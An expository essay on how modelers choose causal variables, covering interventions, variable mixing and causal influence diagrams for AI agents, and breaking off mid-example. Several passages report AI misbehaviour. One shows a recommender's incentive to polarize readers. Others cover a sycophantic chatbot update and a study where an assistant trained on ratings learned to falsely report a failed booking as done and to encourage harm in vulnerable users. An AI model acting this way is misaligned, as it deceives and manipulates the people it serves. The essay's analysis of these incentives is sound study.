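# Criteria for choosing causal variables, and their use in modeling AI agents

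## Causal models, interventions and influence diagrams

A causal model is a mathematical description of how some features of a system depend on others. The method goes back to 1920s statistics and the American biologist Sewall Wright, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists computer science, econometrics and epidemiology among the fields that have contributed to it since. Researchers can use a causal model to work out which variables will correlate, what would have happened if something had gone differently, and what will happen if someone intervenes to change one part of the system.

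Every causal model starts from a list of variables that the modeler chooses, and two modelers who choose different variables can draw different graphs of the same system. Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the standard framework defines causal effects relative to variables it assumes to be suitable, and has no procedure for checking that assumption. Philosophers have proposed tests for a good choice, and most of these tests rely on the idea of an intervention.

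### Structural equations

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, and the set of those values is its range. The range is often 0 and 1, for an event that happens or doesn't. It can also have more values, as when a sociologist codes a person's education from 0 (no high school) to 5 (a doctorate).

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, explain the rest with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist might start. They use three variables, each with the range 0 and 1:

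- L = 1 if lightning strikes
- ML = 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match
- F = 1 if the forest burns

If either cause is enough by itself, the equation for the fire is F = max(L, ML), so F is 1 whenever at least one of them is 1. If a fire needs both causes, the equation is F = min(L, ML). The equality sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so L and ML determine F, but not the reverse. For example, a fire that starts from a campfire does not cause lightning to strike.

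Lightning and arsonists have causes too, but a model can't include every cause. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while endogenous variables get theirs from the model's equations. Halpern and Hitchcock combine everything that determines the lightning and the match into a single exogenous variable U, whose value is a pair (i, j), with L = i and ML = j. For example, U = (1, 0) means there is lightning and no arsonist. Once U is set, the equations determine the other variables. The model leaves out oxygen and dry wood because the modeler takes them for granted.

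A structural equation model consists of the variables, their ranges and the equations. Its graph has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in Y's equation. Modelers usually leave U out of the graph, so the graph of the forest fire is L → F ← ML. L and ML are the parents, or direct causes, of F. "Direct" means only that no other variable in the model comes in between. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The models here are acyclic, meaning that no directed path leads from a variable back to itself.

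A graph contains less information than the equations behind it. The max forest and the min forest have the same graph, but a match alone starts a fire in the max forest, while a fire in the min forest also requires lightning.

### Interventions

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside the model. The chosen value replaces the variable's own equation, and every other equation stays the same. An intervention that sets X to x is written do(X = x), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work gave the framework its present form. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows that point into X.

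On a day when lightning strikes and the arsonist is also at work, U = (1, 1). The intervention do(ML = 0) represents someone stopping the arsonist. It replaces the equation for the match with ML = 0 but leaves L at 1, so F = max(1, 0) = 1 and the forest still burns. Only do(L = 0) and do(ML = 0) together give F = 0. In the min forest, do(ML = 0) alone would be enough. Setting F = 1, say with a controlled burn, changes neither L nor ML, because changes travel only along the arrows.

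Setting a variable is different from observing it. Atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so a low reading is evidence that a storm is coming. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the pressure, so it doesn't make a storm more likely. In symbols, P(storm | reading = low) is greater than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

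Replacing an equation is an operation on paper, and the philosopher James Woodward asked what a process in the world would have to be like to do the same job. His answer, in Dong's rendering, is that a process I is an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets three conditions:

1. I takes over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer make any difference to it.
2. I has no route to Y except through X. Handing out pills in a drug trial can fail here: patients may recover because somebody gave them a pill (the placebo effect) even though the drug does nothing.
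3. I is statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by a route that bypasses X. An experimenter who checks the pressure before deciding where to put the barometer needle breaks this condition, and will find needle and storm still going together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds a fourth condition: the intervention I must leave unchanged any causes of Y that are not on the path from I through X to Y. A randomized trial comes close to an ideal intervention because it uses something like a coin flip to assign who takes the drug.

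The causal effect of X on Y is then the difference in Y, or in its probability distribution, when ideal interventions set X to different values. These interventions don't have to be feasible. Woodward's example is the effect on the tides of doubling the distance to the moon. Newtonian mechanics determines this effect even if every physically possible way of moving the moon would break one of the conditions for an ideal intervention. But as Dong notes, the definition does require the variables to be logically independent of each other. If X and Y overlap in meaning, the effect of X on Y is undefined.

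### General claims, actual causes and the Markov condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes general causation, as in "Drowsy driving causes crashes," from actual causation, as in "The drought caused the famine." Actual causation relates particular events, here one drought and the famine it caused.

Even in a causal model of a single case, the equations alone do not identify actual causes. The forest model can describe one forest on one afternoon, but its equations still specify only what would happen under each possible intervention, and they are the same whether or not there was a fire. Finding an actual cause also requires the values the variables took and a rule for identifying causes from them.

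The but-for test that lawyers use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A, fails when there is both lightning and a match. The forest would have burned without the match, and it would also have burned without the lightning, so the test counts neither as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock use a definition from earlier work by Halpern and Pearl, which lets A count as a cause if B depends on A under some contingency. If the arsonist drops no match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match.

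Definitions of actual causation must limit which contingencies count. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock would have. Billy's throw would have made a difference if Suzy had not thrown, but that should not make it a cause. No definition so far matches people's intuitions in every such case. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective because the choice of variables is, even though the world determines which equations are correct once the variables are chosen.

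The causal Markov condition connects causal models to statistics. Under this condition, a variable is statistically independent of everything else in the model except its own effects, given its direct causes. For example, once the atmospheric pressure is given, the barometer reading carries no further information about the storm. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds in an acyclic model if the unmodeled influences on the different variables are independent of each other. If a modeler leaves out pressure, the condition is no longer guaranteed, and the barometer and the storm will be correlated although neither causes the other.

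### Causal influence diagrams

Nothing in these models makes a choice in pursuit of a goal. Even the arsonist is only a variable with a value that comes from outside. Decision analysts have long drawn influence diagrams, graphs with special nodes for choices and payoffs, to help people decide well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the tool around and use it to predict what a machine learning system will do if developers train it toward a given objective. Their causal influence diagram is an acyclic causal graph with three kinds of node:

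- Chance nodes, usually circles, stand for aspects of the environment. Everitt and colleagues call them structure nodes.
- Decision nodes, usually squares, stand for what the agent chooses.
- Utility nodes, usually diamonds, hold the numbers that the agent is out to maximize. No arrows leave them.

An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. The link doesn't specify how the agent uses that value. The decision node has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a possibly randomized rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Adding the policy as the missing equation turns the influence diagram into an ordinary structural equation model, which can be intervened on like any other. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

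The arrows modelers leave out of a diagram matter as much as the ones they include. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw a diagram of an AI system that uses a report of three measurements to answer questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the system cannot observe it, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the system's answer. There is also no arrow from sunshine to the system's utility, because the developers cannot observe sunshine either and so cannot base a reward on it.

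Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to ask which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. In their running example, a system recommends posts to a user and gets its utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the clicks. They ask whether the recommender has a reason to change the user's opinions.

The definition compares two quantities. One is the expected utility under an optimal policy, given what the agent observes. The other is the expected utility if everything went the same way except that the variable of interest, X, took the value it would have had under some other decision d. If X_d is that value, there is an instrumental control incentive on X when, for every optimal policy,

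E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

Suppose that an apolitical post gets one click. A political post gets one click fewer from the same reader, but it also polarizes the reader, and a polarized reader clicks two more times. The political post therefore earns 1 − 1 + 2 = 2 clicks and is the better choice. If the reader saw the political post but had the opinions that an apolitical post would have produced, the post would earn 1 − 1 = 0 clicks. Because this differs from 2, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions, meaning that some of the post's effect on clicks comes from changing those opinions.

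Working this out takes numbers that a designer often lacks, but the main result on the subject needs only the graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, so swapping in X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X does not affect the utility. Conversely, for any graph that has such a path, they construct a set of equations under which the incentive exists.

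Saying that a graph admits an incentive means only that the incentive is possible. A missing path rules it out, but when there is a path, the two expectations could still be equal with different numbers on the same graph. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it takes the causal arrows as given. It doesn't cover side effects either, since an optimal policy may predictably change a variable without any incentive to do so if that variable has no path to the utility.

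In the recommender diagram, the user's original opinions lie on no path from the decision, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them, even if controlling them would be useful. The opinions influenced by the posts do lie on such a path. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing that path by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained user model instead of real clicks. This works only if the model predicts the clicks of the user as they originally were, because the problem returns if its predictions reflect the effect of earlier posts.

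### An assistant and its ratings

A chatbot is a good test case for how to choose variables. A user asks it a question, it replies, the user rates the reply, and developers train the model to get high ratings.

Something close to this happened on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behavior. Before the release, the few users who tried the new model had seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

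*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of user ratings by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user could not see. It learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a setting modeled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize these users from cues in the conversation and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may rate differently, and the paper argues only that a small minority plausibly gives feedback of this kind.

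The simplest diagram of the assistant has three nodes:

question → reply → rating

The question is a chance node, the reply is the decision and the rating is the utility. The arrow from question to reply is an information link. Applying the path criterion to this diagram shows no incentive to influence anything about the user, because the diagram has no node for anything about the user. The criterion covers only the nodes that a modeler has drawn.

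The three-node diagram is one of several options. A modeler could add an arrow from question to rating, since whether a reply pleases the user depends on what they asked, or a node for what the user believes after reading the reply. Friedl and colleagues, who model similar question-answering systems, give the evaluator a node separate from the utility. They also explicitly assume that the developers and the AI system agree on the set of variables, and leave cases where they disagree to future work.

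## How the choice of variables changes the causal graph

Adding a node to the chatbot diagram, such as one for the user's beliefs, adds information, so the path criterion can find more incentives. But the choice of variables can matter even when it neither adds nor removes information. Two modelers can each describe the same system completely, using variables that can be translated into each other's, and still end up with different causal graphs.

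### Two particles, described twice

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows this with a pair of particles, each of which has a position along a line. P1[t] and P2[t] are their positions at time t. Each particle stays where it is unless something from outside moves it:

- P1[t] = P1[t−1]
- P2[t] = P2[t−1]

Across a large population of such pairs, the starting positions are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal graph is two separate chains:

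P1[0] → P1[1] → P1[2] → …

P2[0] → P2[1] → P2[2] → …

Now describe the same particles with two other variables:

- C = 2·P1 + P2
- D = P1 + 2·P2

C and D carry the same information as P1 and P2, because P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3. Substituting these into the original equations gives C[t] = C[t−1] and D[t] = D[t−1]. So C and D also form two separate chains, and changing C without changing D has no effect on D at any later time.

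However, P1 and P2 are independent, while C and D each have variance 5 and have covariance 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Neither C nor D causes the other, and Spirtes rejects the seemingly obvious explanation that the two positions are their common cause. In his models a cause always comes before its effect, but C and D at a given time are functions of the two positions at that same time. C and D are another way of describing the positions, and nothing else in the system could be the common cause.

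The causal Markov condition therefore holds for the positions but fails for C and D, which are correlated even though the model omits no common cause. A researcher who measured only C and D and assumed the condition held would infer a causal connection that doesn't exist.

### What counts as changing one variable

Spirtes calls an action a manipulation of a set of variables B if it sets the variables in B and leaves every other variable in the model at the value it would have had without the action. Suppose the particles start at 2 and 3. The table below shows two actions in both descriptions.

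| | P1 | P2 | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P1 to 0, leave P2 alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4, leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving the first particle by hand changes P1 without changing P2, but it changes both C and D. Changing C alone requires moving both particles, by amounts that keep P1 + 2·P2 the same. So whether an action manipulates only one variable depends on which other variables are in the set. The same is true of interventions, because an intervention on one variable must not directly change any other variable the modeler has included.

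The choice of variables also affects which incentives an influence diagram admits. Suppose an agent can move only the first particle, and its utility is that particle's position. In the first description, there is a path from the decision through P1 to the utility but none through P2, so the agent can't have an instrumental control incentive on P2. In the second description, the decision affects both C and D, and the utility is (2C − D)/3, so the graph admits an incentive on each of them. D depends partly on the position of the second particle, which the agent can't move and has no reason to care about. The agent is the same in both descriptions, but the second graph doesn't show that it has no reason to influence the second particle.

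The positions do seem like the right variables here, and Spirtes considers a physical reason for this. They belong to separate regions of space. Setting C to a chosen value while leaving D alone would require placing each particle according to where the other one is at the same instant. No signal travels fast enough for that, so there is no reliable mechanism for manipulating C by itself.

He doesn't think this helps in general, for two reasons. First, predictions about a manipulation hold whether or not anyone can produce it reliably or knows it has happened. People often assume that passing a law or giving a drug manipulates a single variable, but they typically don't know this beforehand. Second, outside physics the variables rarely occupy separate places. GDP and inflation are properties of the same economy, and IQ and an authoritarian personality can be properties of the same person.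 I find the second reason stronger, because it means the test can't be used in the sciences where researchers are least sure of their variables.

### When one arrow becomes a loop

In the particle example the arrows survive the translation and only the statistics go wrong. If the original variables affect each other, the arrows change too. Spirtes takes a system in which A causes B, with background factors eA and eB:

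- A = eA
- B = 3A + eB

The graph is A → B. He then mixes A and B as before, so that C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Once the system has settled, the equations for the new variables are:

- C = D − eC
- D = (4/3)·C + (1/3)·eD

Here eC = 2eA + eB and eD = eA + 2eB. C and D depend on each other, so the graph contains a loop. The background factors eC and eD are correlated because each contains both eA and eB. A modeler who started from C and D would describe a feedback system instead of the single cause and single effect they would see with A and B.

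Loops and correlated background factors make causal inference from data harder. Many algorithms reconstruct a graph from the pattern of statistical independencies, and the simplest ones assume that neither is present. Other algorithms allow one or the other, but they take more computation and give less informative answers. When Spirtes wrote, no known algorithm was provably reliable with both.

Spirtes can restore the Markov condition by drawing a double-headed arrow between correlated background factors. Modelers already use this arrow for a hidden common cause, and he also uses it for variables that are mixtures of something else. He proves that for linear systems with normally distributed variables, the condition then holds after any such translation. But a correlation between two variables, taken alone, no longer supports any causal conclusion, because mixing might have produced it. The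 absence of a correlation is still informative if we assume that causal influences don't cancel exactly.

### Rescaling and mixing

Some changes of variables are harmless, including any one-to-one rescaling of a single variable, such as measuring height in inches instead of feet. If X and Y are independent, then F(X) and G(Y) are independent for any functions F and G, because F(X) contains no information that X lacks. If F and G are one-to-one, the reverse also holds, because X and Y can be recovered from F(X) and G(Y).

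Applying a function that isn't one-to-one to a variable can hide a dependence. If X is either −1 or 1 and Y equals X, then X² is always 1, so it is independent of Y, although X determines Y completely.

Mixing is different because each new variable depends on both old ones. Replacing height and weight with their sum and difference loses no information. But even if height and weight were independent, their sum and difference would be correlated unless height and weight had equal variances in the chosen units.

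That exception applies to the particles, whose positions have equal variances. P1 + P2 and P1 − P2 are therefore uncorrelated and, if the positions are normally distributed, fully independent. The sum and difference then satisfy the Markov condition just as well as the positions do. Spirtes points out that linear systems with normal distributions always have infinitely many such variable sets, so a preference for independent variables can rule out C and D but can't single out the positions.

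Other distributions make the change of variables easier to detect. Suppose each position is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum and the difference are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because if the sum is 2, both particles must be at 1 and the difference must be 0. Statisticians use this kind of dependence to recover independent sources from mixtures, a method called independent component analysis. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, propose using it to detect badly defined variables before they cause errors in a causal search. This can only work if the underlying sources are independent and not normally distributed, and a researcher needs some reason to believe that both conditions hold.

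### Green, grue and experiments

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" implies that the emeralds nobody examines before that date are green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that they are blue.

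The date in grue's definition doesn't show that grue is artificial, because green can also be defined using the date. If "bleen" is defined like grue with the colors swapped, then green is whatever is grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. C and D have the same relation to the positions, so each pair looks like a gerrymandered mixture when defined in terms of the other.

The general result takes a little matrix algebra. A linear model can be written as x = Bx + e, where x is the list of variables, B holds the strengths of the arrows and e is the list of background factors. Let T be any invertible mixing of the variables, so that y = Tx. Then

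y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te,

which is another linear model, with different arrows and different background factors. The two matrices B and TBT⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether the system settles down over time. So if one description has an equilibrium, the other does too, and the existence of an equilibrium can't help to choose between them. Eberhardt calls this indistinguishability "quite general." His analysis covers models in which the background factors stay constant while the system settles, and he leaves open whether the same holds if they change at every step.

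Eberhardt examines how far experiments can settle the choice of variables. A researcher who favors the positions will describe the experiment in the second row of the particle table as a change to P1 alone, while one who favors C and D will describe it as a change to both C and D. They agree on where the particles end up and on everything that happens afterwards. The result favors the positions only if the experimenter already knows that the action touched just one variable, and this depends on the choice of variables that the experiment was supposed to test. The experimenter may know something about the action itself, for example that the hand came near only one of the particles. That is useful evidence, but it is the same physical evidence about location that Spirtes found to be missing in psychology and economics.

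Eberhardt also considers a preference for simpler causal systems. This favors A → B over a loop with correlated background factors. It doesn't help us choose between describing two normally distributed positions directly and describing them by their sum and difference, because both descriptions are equally simple.

### Whether causation is relative to the variable set

The descriptions so far have used different variables. Philosophers disagree about a simpler case, in which one modeler uses only some of another's variables.

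Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y relative to a variable set if some intervention on X would change Y while interventions keep every other variable in the set fixed. In a model of a doorbell that includes only the button and the bell, the button is a direct cause of the bell. If the modeler adds the current in the wire, the button is no longer a direct cause, because pressing it does not affect the bell while the current is fixed at zero.

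Direct causation could be defined in two ways that don't depend on the choice of variables, but neither works well. The first counts X as a direct cause of Y if it is one in *some* variable set. The doorbell graph would then have an arrow from button to bell as well as the arrows through the current, and would wrongly imply that the button rings the bell even with the current cut. The second requires that no further variable could ever be put between X and Y. Hardly any claim about direct causes in biology or economics would then be true, since there is nearly always some further step in between.

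This is harmless as long as the button remains a cause of some kind in both models. Woodward's broader notion of cause is the contributing cause. Roughly, X is a contributing cause of Y if a directed path leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off that path are held fixed. Woodward originally defined this notion relative to a variable set too. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that whether X causes Y would then depend on the perspective of whoever chose the variables.

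Body temperature shows what is at stake. Exercise heats the body, and it also makes people sweat, which cools them. Suppose that the two effects cancel exactly, with E for exercise, S for sweating and T for temperature in degrees Celsius:

- S = 2E
- T = 37 + 2E − S

In a model with only exercise (E) and temperature (T), no intervention on exercise changes the temperature, so exercise isn't a cause of temperature. If the modeler adds sweating as a variable and fixes it at 0, each unit of exercise raises the temperature by two degrees, so exercise is a cause of temperature in the larger model.

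McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, recounts Woodward's reply that his definition described when a model *correctly represents* X as a contributing cause. X is a contributing cause, without qualification, if a model would correctly represent it as one relative to at least one variable set. On this view, exercise causes changes in temperature whichever variables a modeler chooses, because a set containing sweating exists.

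Strevens answered that this works only if adding variables never turns a cause back into a non-cause. Otherwise, one badly chosen small set could make something count as a cause when a fuller set would show that it isn't. He thought this could happen, because whether an action counts as an intervention depends on the absence of certain other causal connections, and adding variables can reveal those connections.

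Strevens gives the example of an incompetent study of whether bottled water causes heart disease. The experimenter gets people to drink more water by feeding them salty food, and the salt hardens their arteries. According to Strevens, in a model with only salt, water and heart disease, the salt counts as an intervention on water, so water comes out as a cause of heart disease. If the model also includes artery hardening, the salt has a path to heart disease that bypasses water, so it is no longer an intervention on water, and water no longer comes out as a cause.

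McCain replies that the salt was not an intervention even in the small model. An experimenter could give people a fixed amount of water and vary only the salt, and heart disease would change. So salt is a direct cause of heart disease relative to the small set of variables, which disqualifies it as an intervention.

In Strevens's more elaborate version, salty food leads people to drink either bottled water or red wine, and the wine exactly offsets the harm from the salt. McCain's answer is to make people drink so much water that they drink no wine. The salt then makes a difference, and the definition requires this for at least one fixed value of water. I think McCain is right about both examples.

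A deeper difficulty is that the definition of an intervention itself mentions causes. If it means causes relative to a variable set, then whether an action counts as an intervention can change as variables are added to the set. If it means causes without qualification, then Woodward's account of unqualified causation relies on the notion it was meant to define. Strevens doubts that such an account has removed the relativity to a variable set, and McCain grants that it is unclear whether it has.

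In the particle example, suppose the variable set contains P1 and D at the start and P2 one step later. In the third row of the table, P1 goes from 2 to 0, D stays at 8, and the second particle moves from 3 to 4. Relative to this set, P1 looks like a direct cause of the second particle's later position, even though the particles never interact. Woodward can object that the action reached the second particle by a route that bypasses P1, but the set omits the variable needed to show this, the second particle's starting position. So he has to either rely on causal facts from outside the set or require that the set be suitable, which is a requirement on variable choice.

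In the temperature case, his reply also implies that someone could correctly believe that exercise causes changes in body temperature while knowing nothing about sweating and having no idea how to change anyone's temperature through exercise. This is awkward for a theory that explains causation by what people could manipulate. Alternatively, one can accept that causal claims are relative to a variable set but deny that this makes them arbitrary. Once a modeler has chosen exercise and temperature as the variables, it is a fact about human bodies that changing exercise, and nothing else in the model, doesn't change temperature.

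### What makes one choice better than another

Woodward thinks that some variable sets are better than others for causal analysis, and that the goal of an inquiry determines which are better. He denies that this makes causation depend on people's interests. By goals he means broad aims such as causal explanation or prediction, not individual researchers' tastes, such as a psychologist's preference for variables that describe only behavior. Once a researcher has chosen an aim, the system under study determines which variables serve it.

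The barometer reading from the previous section predicts storms well, but changing it doesn't prevent them, and both are facts about the weather. On Woodward's view, a forecaster who uses the reading and a physicist who uses atmospheric pressure don't hold conflicting causal beliefs, because the forecaster isn't making causal claims. Many of the forecaster's predictions would be false if someone took them as predictions about interventions.

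Two researchers can also share an aim but study different things, in which case they will use different variables and both can be right. One may want to know how a single ion channel in a neuron opens and closes, and another how the neuron's overall circuit produces an electrical pulse.

Woodward judges variables largely by how they relate to one another. This fits the examples above, where C seems fine until one asks how it relates to D. He favors sets of variables that give graphs with few arrows and relationships that stay stable across changing circumstances. He also gives weight to what people can actually manipulate and measure. Some philosophers find this too human-centered. He answers that there are often physical reasons why people can control one quantity and not another. The pressure of a gas, for example, is stable at the scale at which people work, while most other quantities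 one could define from its molecules are not.

Halpern and Hitchcock concede more than Woodward does, accepting that the choice of variables is partly subjective. They differ partly because Woodward is mostly concerned with general causation, which an intervention can in principle test, while Halpern and Hitchcock are concerned with actual causation. Whether one event is an actual cause of another can change with the model, even when everyone agrees about what every intervention would do.

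Woodward still disagrees with Halpern and Hitchcock about what happens when two people share a goal and choose different variables. Woodward thinks facts about the system should usually favor one choice, or show that the two people were asking different questions. Halpern and Hitchcock allow that both models may be reasonable and that the two people may reach different verdicts. Spirtes's and Eberhardt's results give Halpern and Hitchcock some support, because when the particles' positions are normally distributed, the data and the simplicity of the graph don't single out one choice. But the results don't show that every choice is equally good. Even in that case, knowing how someone moved the particles would be a reason to prefer the positions as the variables.

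## Logical distinctness and independent manipulability

The positions of the two particles and the mixtures C and D are both workable descriptions, and the dispute is over which is better. Some variable sets are unworkable because two of the variables overlap in meaning, or because the values of a single variable do. Philosophers of causation largely agree that modelers should avoid such sets, but they disagree about when two variables overlap, since that depends on what a modeler counts as possible.

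### Saying "hello" loudly

The philosopher David Lewis analyzed causation as a kind of dependence, much as the but-for test does, but he required that a cause and its effect have no logical relation to each other. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If she hadn't said "hello," she couldn't have said it loudly, so the loud greeting depends on the greeting. But her saying "hello" doesn't cause her to say it loudly, because the dependence is logical.

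Lewis added this requirement as an extra clause. Halpern and Hitchcock apply it to causal models, where it is needed because a structural equation model allows interventions on several variables at once, in any combination. Let H1 = 1 if Martha says "hello" and H2 = 1 if she says "hello" loudly. The intervention do(H1 = 0, H2 = 1) would require Martha to say "hello" loudly without saying "hello." This is impossible, so the intervention is meaningless, and so is any question about its effects. A single variable avoids the problem, with the value 0 if Martha doesn't say "hello," 1 if she says it quietly and 2 if she says it loudly.

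Logical distinctness requires that the values of different variables not include, exclude or define one another. According to McDonald's survey *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, this requirement keeps the interventions in a model from representing something impossible, and it separates causation from other kinds of dependence. Some non-causal dependence is not strictly logical. McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* gives the examples of an apple that is red because it is crimson and a table whose left-hand side is wooden because the whole table is.

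This mistake is easy to make in an influence diagram. Suppose someone adds a node for "the reply flatters the user" to the chatbot diagram, next to the node for the reply. The path criterion then admits an instrumental control incentive on flattery, because the diagram contains the path reply → flattery → rating. But flattery is a property of the reply, not a separate effect of it, so nobody could set the reply to a particular honest sentence and also set flattery to 1.

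### One value at a time

The values of a single variable must also be exclusive, meaning that no two can hold together, and exhaustive, meaning that at least one must hold. McDonald treats both as formal requirements, because a variable in a structural equation model always has exactly one value. The values "open" and "closed" meet both conditions for a door. A chatbot's reply can both flatter and correct the user, or do neither, so "flatters the user" and "corrects the user" fail both conditions.

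Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that any careful modeler would give different variables logically related values, but they think it is less obvious that the values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive. In their example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. Suppose a modeler uses one variable H, with H = 1 if Suzy's rock hits and H = 0 if Billy's does. H would need two values at once if both rocks hit, and it would have no value if both missed. This problem is easy to overlook because exactly one rock hits the bottle in the actual case.

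Because of this mistake, Suzy's throw doesn't count as a cause of the shattering. Whichever value H has, some rock has hit the bottle and broken it, so the shattering doesn't depend on her throw under any contingency. With a separate variable for each hit, the modeler can make Billy's rock miss and see that the bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws.

A variable can also lack a value when all its possible values presuppose something false. Suppose that Jones dies just before his 80th birthday. A theory that explains causation by dependence seems to imply that his birth caused his death, since he wouldn't have died if he had never been born. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a variable D, which is 1 if Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday and 0 if he lives on. Both values presuppose that he was born, so if the model also contains a variable for his birth and someone sets it to 0, D has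 no value. A modeler who has chosen D therefore can't conclude that Jones's birth caused his death.

This removes an odd conclusion, but it does so by making the question impossible to ask. A demographer who wanted to know how births affect deaths would need a different variable, such as the number of people who die in a given year, which has a value whether or not Jones exists.

### Every combination of values

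The meaningless intervention on Martha suggests a general test. Let a variable set contain X1, …, Xn, and let R(Xi) be the range of Xi. The set satisfies independent manipulability if, for every choice of values x1 from R(X1), …, xn from R(Xn), the joint intervention

do(X1 = x1, …, Xn = xn)

is possible. With n variables that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. The forest-fire model has eight, and they are all possible, including the one in which lightning strikes, the match drops and the forest doesn't burn, because someone could have soaked the trees. Martha's two variables have four combinations, of which only three are possible.

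Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* quotes Woodward's version, which he calls independent fixability. It requires that separate interventions on each variable be able to produce any combination of the values the variables can take individually. Brad Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded*, which defends higher-level causes within Woodward's framework, calls a similar condition independent manipulability.

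It isn't obvious that independent manipulability adds anything to logical distinctness. McDonald thinks it follows from distinctness, at least at first sight, as long as "possible" means the same thing in both. Two values are distinct if they can occur together, and if all values of different variables can occur together, every combination seems possible.

That inference is right for two variables but can fail for three. An example is the particles' positions P1 and P2 and the mixture C = 2·P1 + P2. No two of these variables exclude each other's values. P1 and P2 can have any values together, and any value of either can occur with any value of C because the other position can make up the difference. But if P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, then C must be 7, and no intervention could make it 8. Total cholesterol has the same relation to the two kinds of cholesterol it sums. Distinctness implies independent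 manipulability only if each variable has to be distinct from all the others taken together, but McDonald's definition compares them two at a time.

The test also rules out less than it may seem to. It rejects a set that contains P1, P2 and C, but it accepts C and D alone, because any pair of values for C and D corresponds to some pair of positions. It also accepts the set containing P1 and D at the start and P2 one step later, in which the first particle looked like a cause of the second one's position. The test therefore does not settle which variables to use in Spirtes's and Eberhardt's examples, and a modeler needs other grounds for preferring the positions.

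### Which impossibilities count

A combination of values can be impossible in several senses, some of which would make the test too strict to be useful. Nobody can stop a lightning strike, so do(L = 0) is impossible in practice on a stormy afternoon. If that disqualified L, most of astronomy and geology would have no usable variables. Requiring physical possibility would also be too strict, since even Woodward's example of moving the moon may not be physically possible.

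A more basic reason not to use physical possibility is that no sufficient cause could then be a separate variable from its effect. Given how forests and matches work, a lit match in dry wood leads to a fire. If the test allowed only combinations that can arise while every mechanism operates as usual, "match and no fire" would be impossible, and the match and the fire could not be two variables. An intervention disturbs one of the mechanisms, so the test has to include combinations that could arise if someone disturbed a mechanism.

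The impossibilities that matter are those that no such disturbance could remove. Woodward's list of their sources includes definitional, logical and mathematical relations and the relation of part to whole. McDonald quotes a version that also includes supervenience, discussed below. Philosophers often add "metaphysical" impossibility, which is harder to pin down. A standard example is a glass that contains water but no H2O. The description isn't contradictory, but since water is H2O, nobody could add one without the other. A modeler shouldn't have separate variables for them, although people once used both words without knowing that they stood for the same thing. Whether a variable set passes the test can therefore depend on a discovery about the world.

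### A train with two tracks

Philosophers often test theories of causation with a story about a train. An engineer throws a switch that sends the train down the left track instead of the right. The two tracks join again before the station, so the train arrives on time either way. Most people think that throwing the switch did not cause the train to arrive.

Halpern and Hitchcock compare three ways to model this case. Let S = 1 if the engineer throws the switch, and A = 1 if the train arrives. If these are the only variables, A is 1 whatever S is, so throwing the switch is not a cause of the arrival. This fits the common judgment, but the model cannot represent a train that fails to arrive.

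The next option is to add a variable for each track, with LT = 1 if the train goes down the left track and RT = 1 if it goes down the right:

- LT = S
- RT = 1 − S
- A = max(LT, RT)

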